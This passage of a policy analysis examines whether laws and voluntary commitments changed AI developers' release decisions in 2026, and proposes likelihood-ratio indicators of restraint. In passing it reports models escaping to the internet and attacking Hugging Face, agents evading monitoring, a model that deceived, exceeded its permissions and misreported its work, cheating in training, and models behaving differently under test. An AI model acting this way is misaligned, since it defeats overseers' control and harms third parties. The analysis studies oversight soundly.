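OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. This pause covered the training of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found.

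OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough to resume training. Three weeks later, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

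### Astra's restricted launch and its cancelled successor

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical threshold. It wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over the previous weeks, and that its safeguards were now sufficient. It released the model within days as GPT-6 Astra. The launch came about four weeks after the first warning, but outsiders cannot calculate how late it was because OpenAI never published a planned date.

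OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to offer them later to more people who defend computer systems. Ordinary customers got a model that refuses more requests and sometimes interrupts legitimate work. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6. That improvement does not measure the delay's effect, because OpenAI also credits new training methods.

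This is the strongest evidence that a company's own framework restrained it. The framework defined the threshold before Astra existed and required stronger protections for any model that crossed it, and OpenAI cited it repeatedly. But the government had intervened twice in June over models with weaker hacking abilities than Astra's, so OpenAI might have restricted those features even without a framework, to avoid a third intervention. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily.

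On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, instead of launching it in October as planned. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision came just before the company's developer conference, an obvious occasion for presenting a new product.

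Cancelling a model costs a company more than delaying one by two weeks, but OpenAI still had other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. The faults also made the new model harder to sell. Its main attraction was that it could do longer tasks with less supervision, and few companies would pay for an unsupervised assistant that misreports what it has done. Safety and product quality were therefore both reasons to cancel, and Jain cited OpenAI's own standards, not an outside rule.

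It is also unclear whether the decision is permanent. Gangwar describes the launch as cancelled, while Rai writes that OpenAI shelved it and gives no new date. The launch will only have been delayed if OpenAI retrains the model and sells it under another number.

Meta's case is the least informative. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had cited the company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Without the planned release date, the length of the delay or the test results, his remark provides very little evidence.

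### What explains the decisions

The table includes one decision that Anthropic disclosed only in August. In April the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning exercises and scoring rules for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them.

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Reason, rule or body cited | What the company gave up | Other possible causes |
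|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview withheld, April | Anthropic | Safeguards not good enough | About two months of general sales | Fear of blame; computing capacity |
| Training exercises frozen, April | Anthropic | Its own quality checks | About a month of changes | Faulty exercises make worse models |
| Fable 5 suspended, June | US Commerce Department | Export-control law | All sales for 18 days | Amazon's report prompted the order |
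| GPT-5.6 restricted, June–July | OpenAI, at the White House's request | The order of 2 June | Most customers for 13 days | Unfinished testing; the Fable 5 order |
| Training paused, July–August | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack; own framework | Two weeks of some training; the largest run until 28 August | Liability; possible new laws |
| Astra delayed and restricted, August–September | OpenAI | Own framework | Up to four weeks; general sale of advanced hacking features | Hugging Face attack; fear of government intervention |
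| Some training and tests paused, August | Anthropic | Incidents during tests | Several weeks of riskier training | OpenAI's example; liability |
| Training paused again, September | OpenAI | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days of training its most capable models | Public scrutiny since July |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | OpenAI | Own safety standards | An October launch | Product quality; newer models already on sale |
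| Muse model delayed, by September | Meta | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | Unknown |

Some causes could apply to almost any row. For example, a company that plans to sell shares wants to avoid a scandal but also wants new products to show investors, so the plan could lengthen or shorten a delay.

Incidents best explain the three pauses of July to September. Any company whose product had just broken into somebody else's systems would probably stop and investigate, even without a governance regime. The governance patchwork could have made the pauses longer or more thorough, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

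Government power explains the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI's framework deserves much of the credit for how the company handled Astra, though fear of the government and the recent attack make its exact share hard to determine. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have relied largely on their own judgment in their decisions about Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. That judgment may have been sound, but relying on it is different from being held to a rule.

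The companies' public statements barely mention international and voluntary governance measures. OpenAI published three statements about Astra and its summer pauses, and Anthropic three about Fable 5 and its own pauses. None of the six mentions the Seoul commitments, the EU's Code of Practice or California's SB 53. This is only weak evidence that these measures had no influence, because a company's lawyers may consider a rule that its public statements leave out. But the companies had strong reason to publicize that they were keeping their promises, as OpenAI did with its own framework.

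Threatened laws may also have had some effect. The office of US Rep. Ted Lieu republished an article on Astra that also describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A developer might slow down to make such a law seem unnecessary. The bill could then restrain the developer without ever passing, but the company would be unlikely to give that as its reason.

### Accounts from inside the companies

Outsiders have inferred most of these causes from dates and public statements. People who attended the meetings could identify the causes much more reliably, but most of those who have spoken did so with the company's approval. Glaese and Jain, for example, were explaining OpenAI's decisions to the press on its behalf. Altman's message to employees about GPT-5.6 is somewhat better evidence because he was addressing people who knew the original plan, though he would have expected the message to leak.

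Anthropic's account of the spring is more informative because parts of it are embarrassing. The company admits that some training runs had accidentally used the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of its training exercises. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In its later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this severe.

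These admissions are fairly credible because companies seldom invent them. They suggest that the pressure to quickly produce training material overwhelmed quality control until somebody had the authority to stop the work for a month. Anthropic attributes the freeze to the state of its training system and doesn't cite any clause of its safety framework.

Independent investigators have had access that journalists lack, but they have mostly not examined how companies decide when to release models. METR and Redwood studied how OpenAI's agents behaved and how well the company contained them, but neither group has explained why managers chose a particular release date. An investigator can establish that a safeguard failed without learning who wanted to launch anyway.

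Former employees have sometimes been blunter. William Saunders, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He was describing a period before the safeguards of 2026. He had left because he had lost confidence in the company, so he was not a neutral witness, though that doesn't make him wrong. Current employees take a greater risk by speaking, and OpenAI's dismissal of three of them in October probably reminded their colleagues of that.

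OpenAI's internal launch calendar from July would be even better evidence, if a court ever made the company produce it. If it listed Astra for early September, the announced delay cost the company almost nothing in sales. If it listed Astra for 10 August, OpenAI gave up more than three weeks of sales, and the minutes of meetings after 6 August might show whether managers argued about the framework, the government or the attack.

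### Why announced delays mislead

Companies announce delays when doing so makes them look good, and withholding a model as too dangerous also signals to customers how powerful it is. By August 2026 "pacing" had become a term of praise in the industry, and OpenAI told reporters that its two-week pause was evidence that it was pacing its development. Anthropic waited until 31 August, the day before it released Fable 5.1, to describe its April freeze and its February decision to discard three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model had learned to cheat.

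The delays may still have been real. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company paused tests because of real incidents, which had done little to improve its image. But companies decide separately whether to delay and whether to tell the public, and we hear about the cases where they chose to do both.

Companies don't publicize rushed launches. For example, the public learned from The Washington Post, not from OpenAI, that GPT-4o's safety tests in 2024 lasted one week.

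An outsider who counts only announced delays can wrongly conclude that a developer is slowing down. Suppose Halden AI postpones two models by three weeks each and announces both delays. In the same year it brings three others forward by three weeks each by cutting their testing, without announcing it. The announced delays total six weeks, but the unannounced changes total nine, so the five releases came a net three weeks earlier than planned.

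The record can also make companies look less restrained than they are. If Halden's managers decide not to build a dangerous feature because of a rule, there is no product to delay and nothing to announce. Anthropic's product teams stopped developing most new features for part of spring 2026 while about 150 engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy. Customers had not heard of those features, so they could not notice the pause, and the company did not publish the details until the end of August.

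## Comparing voluntary promises with law

Developers' launch plans are private, but laws take effect, and sometimes end, on public dates. If a developer changes its conduct when a legal duty takes effect, or drops a practice when the duty ends, the law is a plausible cause.

Following the same companies before and after a law takes effect is more useful than comparing law with voluntary promises in general, because it partly avoids confusing the effects of the rules with differences in the systems they cover. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, assessed six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories, and warned that six cases can't establish causation. The voluntary commitments had the weakest design in the sample, but they also covered some of the most capable systems, so either could explain their failures.

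### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires all companies that make general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Models already on the market when the duties began have extra time to comply (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The Code of Practice is voluntary, but its safety chapter requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

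California's SB 53 places its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

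| Law | When it applies | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

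The RAISE Act imposes duties similar to those in SB 53 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Any effect it has had so far must come from companies preparing for it. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. The more such laws overlap, the harder it will be to attribute a change in conduct to any one of them.

A large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53 and can be penalized, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The company still writes the framework, so it decides how much to promise. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*.

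The penalty under SB 53 is also small. If Halden AI had revenue of $10 billion a year, one violation would cost it at most $1 million, which is less than an hour's revenue. Its largest fine under the EU's rules would be $300 million. A $1 million fine is unlikely to stop a launch, though a public finding that Halden broke the law might hurt it more.

### Fuller frameworks and weaker pledges

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. All five had published something earlier, so the question is what the new versions added.

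Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models to its framework. The EU's list of risks includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use. This match is better evidence of legal influence than the timing alone, because a company that revised its framework purely for its own reasons would be less likely to choose the same subjects. But the EU's code came out of long consultations, and its drafters may have taken some of those subjects from the companies.

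Other additions had less substance. xAI expanded its framework, but the institute found no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that breaches a threshold. The institute also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company "rather than after". By then, SB 53 had for six months required OpenAI to describe how it handled such risks. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI, so requiring a company to describe how it handles a risk does not ensure that it handles the risk well.

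Four of the five companies, all except xAI, had also weakened or withdrawn their pledges to pause, even as they wrote more about risk. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, and the companies improved their coverage of those subjects, but the law doesn't require a pause pledge. We would expect this pattern if the law affected the companies, but also if writing about risk is simply easier than pausing.

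SB 53 may encourage companies to weaken or drop their written promises. Once breaking a written promise is illegal, a lawyer has a good reason to recommend a vaguer one. Anthropic removed its general pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law could have punished Anthropic for breaking the pledge while it was still in the text, but not for openly deleting it. But nobody has shown that this legal incentive changed any company's text. Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI added its exception for rivals in April 2025, before California had passed the law.

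The clearest test of the EU's code may come from its rules on who is responsible for risk. Commitment 8 calls for developers to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must describe the arrangement in their frameworks. Companies were especially weak here when Stelling and colleagues scored them, with a median of zero for having a dedicated risk executive. In July 2026 it was still unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. If signatories now name such a body and Meta doesn't, the code will be a plausible cause.

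### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that the company's own framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

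OpenAI replied that it needed them only when a high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. It conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

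Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that even if it wasn't, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Before 2026, the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project would have been about the company's sincerity. Under SB 53 it concerns a possible offence, and OpenAI had to claim publicly that it had complied with the law. But the company had written the ambiguous sentence, interpreted it in its own favour and released the model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". If a court sides with OpenAI, other companies will learn that ambiguity protects them, but if it sides with the Midas Project, they may write more precisely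 or promise less.

### Requests, investigations and a lawsuit

The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins gave regulators much more serious incidents to examine. European officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is probably the best sign so far that the AI Act has changed what developers do. Without it, two American companies would have had little reason to tell European officials early about such embarrassing incidents. But a briefing requires little sacrifice, and neither company gave up a product to provide it.

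The AI Office first used its enforcement powers in late August, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the two sets of requests it sent. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training material nor taken part in the office's informal talks.

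The second set is useful evidence about how companies respond to unenforced law. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for more than a year, and dozens of companies had apparently not published one, though some may have had only older models with a later deadline. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. If many summaries appear in the months after the requests, enforcement will be a better explanation than the duty itself.

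The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. It is unclear whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether it covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute its reach. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If she is wrong, the EU's most demanding rules may not apply at some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

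California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission was by then investigating the whole industry and that a coalition of 15 states had asked OpenAI for information. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

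California's first big case against a frontier developer, its suit against OpenAI, claims unfair competition and public nuisance, so it relies mainly on general law that long predates SB 53. Unfair competition includes unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support that claim. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000. An injunction or an order to give up profits could cost OpenAI far more. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

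SB 53's definition of a critical incident may explain the law's small role. The definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. It might not cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers without doing either. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to close this gap by requiring developers to monitor models for such conduct during training and testing. OpenAI had already begun stricter monitoring after the attack, so the amendment would mostly write its existing practice into law, though it might require a rival that monitors less to change.

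California has been more cautious about audits. An earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, included outside audits, but SB 53 dropped them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two laws the governor signed in September 2026 regulate who may audit AI but don't require any developer to have an audit. They let a company use an audit to reduce its legal liability. If developers start buying audits to get that protection, those audits will be easier to attribute to the law than audits bought to keep a promise.

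### Companies that signed the EU's code and companies that didn't

The table groups the nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index by their position on the EU's code.

| Position | Scores in July 2026 (A = 4.0) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Mistral 0.33 | 1.82 |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Refused | Meta 1.32 | 1.32 |
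| Chinese companies without published frameworks | Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 | 0.74 |

The full signatories have the best average, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also led the first Index in 2024, before the code existed, so signing can't explain the lead they already had. Changes in grades don't correspond to who signed, either. Meta rose from a D to a D+ between winter 2025 and July 2026 after refusing to sign, while xAI fell from a D to an F after signing the chapter on safety.

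None of these groups shows what developers would do without the law. Meta must obey the AI Act whether or not it signs the code. The AI Office's August requests also went to Chinese companies, so the Act applies to some of them too, and Chinese companies must also follow Chinese rules. Comparing signatories with non-signatories can therefore test at most the effect of signing, and nine companies are too few to test even that well.

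Mistral is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that European law makes developers safer. The company, which is based in Paris, signed the code but came last in the Index and has published no full safety framework. At the very least, signing the code was a poor indication of how Mistral would behave.

Mistral's grade is weaker evidence against the AI Act. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have one that the public can't see. The strictest duties apply only to the most advanced models, and older models have longer to comply. SB 53 requires publication, but only from developers with revenue above $500 million, a threshold Mistral may not have reached. The institute stopped gathering evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could impose fines. The case against the law will be much stronger if Mistral's models fall under the strictest duties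 and it still has no framework a year after enforcement began.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, provides a longer record of disclosure. It awards companies up to 100 points for disclosing how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025.

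The last figure came four months after the EU's duties began, but it does not show that the law made companies more secretive. The 2025 edition revised the indicators, adding questions about subjects such as data acquisition and monitoring, and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. An average can fall because the questions got harder or because the added companies were more secretive, even if no company disclosed less than before.

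The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, which makes the rise between them easier to interpret, but the researchers changed how they gathered information. They searched for it themselves in 2023, then asked companies to submit reports in 2024. Those reports included facts that had not been public before, so some of the increase came from companies being asked. No frontier developer had a legal duty under the AI Act at the time, so the rise also shows that disclosure can improve without that law.

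To measure the law's effect, the researchers could score the same companies on the same questions before and after August 2025, separating the questions the AI Act covers from those it doesn't. If disclosure rose only on the questions the Act covers, the law would be the most likely explanation.

### The repeal of January 2025

The opposite test is to see what happens when a duty ends. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order had told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, their protections for model weights and their safety test results. The department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never finalized it.

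The legal basis for those reports ended when the order was repealed. Outsiders can't tell how much reporting stopped, because the reports were confidential. More visible practices continued. Companies kept publishing accounts of their tests, several published their first safety frameworks within weeks of the repeal, and the American testing institute kept examining models under a new name.

The order had not required most of these practices, so their survival is little evidence that it hadn't mattered. The frameworks fulfilled a promise made at Seoul, and the institute's access came from voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A fair test of the order's duty to report to the Commerce Department would have to examine that duty specifically, and the public has almost no record of it.

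Even a practice that the order required could have continued either because of the order or regardless of it. Suppose Halden had to report its safety tests in 2024 and still sends the results to the government after the repeal. It may have hired eight testers because of the order and kept them because, by 2025, they had become useful to its engineers and expensive to replace. In that case, the order still affected what Halden did after the repeal. Alternatively, Halden may have employed the same eight people since 2022 and been willing to share their results without the order, in which case the order made no difference. An observer who starts watching in January 2025 could not tell these cases apart, because the team and its work would look the same in both.

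Other rules may also have taken the place of Biden's order. The Seoul deadline was three weeks away, and the EU's duties and SB 53 both took effect within a year. SB 53 used the same threshold as the order, 10²⁶ operations. A company that expected new duties would have had little reason to dismiss its testers for a few months.

A practice that stops after a rule is repealed is much more informative than one that continues, as when drivers sped up after Montana dropped its daytime speed limit. If Halden had dismissed its testers the week after the repeal, we could reasonably conclude that it had employed them because of the order. Halden kept them, so the best evidence of the order's effect is the company's hiring record from before October 2023.

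## Which indicators would show restraint

Halden's hiring record is useful evidence because it would probably look different if the order had made the company hire its testers. Statisticians measure such differences with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if the patchwork changed the decision ÷ chance of the observation if it did not

A ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence either way. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the observation supports the claim that the patchwork changed the decision. A ratio below 1 is evidence against that claim.

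### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A researcher starts with a 30 per cent probability that the patchwork changed Halden AI's decision about releasing its newest model. To use a likelihood ratio, she converts that probability into odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

First she learns that Halden published its safety framework on the promised deadline. She puts the chance of this at 0.9 if the patchwork influences Halden's releases, and still at 0.6 if it doesn't, because a framework is easy to write and looks good. The ratio of 0.9 to 0.6 is 1.5, which raises her odds to about 0.64, or a probability of 39 per cent.

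Suppose she had instead learned that Halden cancelled the launch after an outside evaluator reported a fault, and had seen internal records of the earlier launch date. Most models don't fail so badly, and companies rarely share such records, so she puts the chance of learning both at 0.30 even if the patchwork matters. If it doesn't matter, Halden would have had to cancel for an unrelated reason just after the evaluator's report, and she puts the chance of that at 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 15, the odds rise to about 6.4, and the probability becomes 87 per cent.

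The table shows how far the results move when she changes her inputs.

| Inputs | Probability after the framework | Probability after the cancelled launch |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 39% | 87% |
| Starting probability of 10% | 14% | 63% |
| Starting probability of 50% | 60% | 94% |
| Observation likelier without the patchwork (0.8 for the framework, 0.10 for the launch) | 33% | 56% |
| Observation less likely without the patchwork (0.3 and 0.01) | 56% | 93% |

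The result for the cancelled launch depends heavily on the 2 per cent figure. Raising it to 10 per cent lowers the result from 87 per cent to 56, and few people could say with confidence which figure is right. The internal records are valuable because they justify the lower one. Without them, a reader could not rule out that Halden "cancelled" a launch that was never close to happening.

The deadline works as a hoop test and a cancelled launch as a smoking gun. Missing the deadline would have lowered the probability of restraint at Halden from 30 per cent to about 10, while the absence of a cancelled launch lowers it only to 23.

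Multiplying the likelihood ratios of many weak signs is valid only if each sign adds new information. Ten observations with a ratio of 1.5 each would then take the researcher from 30 per cent to 96. But if Halden's policy team produced all ten, as it easily could, the last nine add almost nothing and she should stay near 39 per cent. Scorecards that add up points for published documents risk counting the same information more than once.

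Evaluators of public programmes already use this method. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne describe its purpose as "increasing our confidence" that a programme had an impact, rather than measuring the impact. A researcher could be nearly certain that an institute delayed Halden's launch by a day, even though such a short delay would hardly matter.

*Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* offers step-by-step guidelines for using the method with historical evidence, but *Return to the Scene of the Crime* argues that practice in the field persistently falls short of its principles, and reports complications even in analysing the evidence of a simple murder. A decision inside an AI company is surely harder to analyse. The sensible use of the numbers is to make people state what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Two researchers who disagree about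 Halden can then find out whether they differ over the starting probability or over the 0.02. Better records could settle only the second disagreement.

### Ranking the indicators

The table ranks seven indicators from weakest to strongest. An innocent explanation is a reason the company might have behaved the same way without the patchwork.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | How a company could game it | Record needed to check it |
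|---|---|---|---|
| Documents published | It had already written the document or wanted the publicity | Publish something vague | Drafts and approvals from before the promise |
| Promises kept | The promise was easy | Promise only what it already does | Practices and plans at the time of signing |
| Access granted | It wanted free expertise | Offer a short test or an outdated version of the model | A dated list of every release, with the terms of access |
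| Findings acted on | Its own staff had already found the fault | Fix the minor faults and publicise those | The evaluator's full findings and the company's own earlier list of faults |
| Releases delayed | The model or the data centre wasn't ready | Announce an early date, then miss it | The internal launch calendar, with a reason for each change |
| Costly promises kept under competition | Its customers would not have switched to the rival | Delete the promise before it becomes costly | Minutes showing that managers could have launched and knew the cost of waiting |
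| Conduct after a rule is withdrawn | A budget cut ended the practice | Keep the team but give it less to do | Staffing and budgets from before the rule until well after its repeal |

This order is a judgment, and it assumes that the researcher has the records in the last column. Without them, some indicators would change places. An announced delay without a launch calendar to confirm it is probably weaker evidence than a fix that an evaluator has confirmed, because software is delayed for many reasons. With the calendar, the delay is stronger evidence, because companies often want to fix faults, as OpenAI did with its biological safeguards, but seldom want to lose sales.

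Keeping a promise despite a competitive disadvantage ranks high as an indicator of restraint because it is easy to predict what the developer would otherwise have done. Suppose a developer, Halden, has a finished model and a rival has just launched a similar one. Halden would almost certainly launch too unless something stopped it. The nearest real case is OpenAI's delay of Astra, which the company attributed to its own framework, though it also had reason to fear the government. Anthropic removed its general pause pledge before facing such a test.

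Developers' conduct after a rule is withdrawn belongs at the bottom of the table only if it changes. This evidence comes too late to protect the rule, but it could help a government decide whether to bring it back.

### What happens when companies know the indicators

Any of these indicators would become less reliable once companies knew people were using it to judge them. This is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of school test scores, which are a good measure of ability but become less useful the more people "teach to the test".

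Likelihood ratios show how much value a measure loses as evidence. Suppose governments start treating a safety framework published on time as proof of good conduct. Companies that the patchwork doesn't otherwise influence now have a strong reason to publish on time, so the chance that such a company does so rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Among companies that it does influence, the chance can rise only a little, from 0.9 to perhaps 0.95. The ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.06. A framework published on time would once have raised the researcher's estimate from 30 per cent to 39 per cent, but now raises it only to 31 per cent, even though the frameworks themselves may be no worse than before.

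One indicator in the scorecard of the White House commitments would be easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues gave all 16 companies a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. It was unclear whether members shared information about risks there, so the researchers did not automatically award the separate point for sharing it. The companies can't have joined to earn the point, because the scorecard did not yet exist. But a company that wanted the point today could get it by filling in a membership form.

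Stronger indicators are harder to game, but companies can still game them. If 20 days of outside testing became the accepted standard, Halden could give evaluators 20 days with a version of the model that its engineers had already replaced. Models also sometimes detect a test and behave differently, so a clean test result may be misleading even if everyone at the company was honest. Rost argues that more disclosure by the company doesn't solve this problem.

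Publishing the indicators but keeping the choice of cases unpredictable might work better than keeping the indicators secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) discusses a similar choice about the metrics inside AI systems, where disclosure can make gaming easier but secrecy leaves outsiders with an incomplete understanding of the system. Secret indicators would also be a poor basis for public judgments of companies, which could reasonably ask what they had done wrong. An auditor could instead announce that it will examine three release decisions a year, for example, and choose them only after the company has made them. Halden would then have to behave well in all its releases, or at least keep convincing records for all of them, which takes more work than preparing one good example.

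### Better records of what changed

Most of the records in the table either don't exist or are never shared outside the company. Several proposals would help, but the ones that would help most in estimating the baseline have received the least attention.

**Change logs for frameworks** are the most developed indicator. Stelling and colleagues called for companies to log and justify their changes, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) has since measured how well companies' own accounts describe their revisions. Zhu traced commitments from one version of a framework to the next and checked whether a reader of the company's account would learn of each material change. Across the eight revisions with such an account, a reader would not have learned of 64 per cent of the 392 changes. That figure includes cases where the company mentioned the general kind of commitment but not how it had changed. For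 30 per cent of the 392 changes, the company didn't mention even the general kind of commitment. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It later removed the figure and compared progress with "historical rates", while saying that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most revisions of its policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that version, including 27 that Anthropic's account did not identify at all.

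Zhu also found that 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and that companies were less likely to disclose a weakening than a strengthening. Including the 173 entirely new commitments lowers the share of weakenings to 48 per cent of all changes, but a new commitment to publish a report may not make up for a lost commitment to stop.

These results need independent checking. Zhu was the only human coder, and Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks on documents that included Anthropic's own. In one check, the models' agreement with the final codes on whether a company had announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The broad pattern stayed the same when the coder changed, and Zhu has released the material so others can repeat the work.

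Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California requires a justification for changes, and the EU's code requires a log of how and why the framework changed, but a company could satisfy either with a general remark about making its safeguards more flexible. Even a full marked-up comparison could hide the one deletion that mattered among hundreds of harmless edits if Halden rewrote every sentence of its framework.

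**Baseline statements** would record what a company does and plans to do before it signs a commitment. The closest existing proposal comes from Wang and colleagues, who want companies to report six months after signing. A statement made before signing would be better because nobody at the company would know yet which account of its past would later suit it.

Halden could cheat by understating its plans so that it later appeared to have made a sacrifice. An auditor could compare the stated plans with the budget, where a plan to hire testers is harder to hide.

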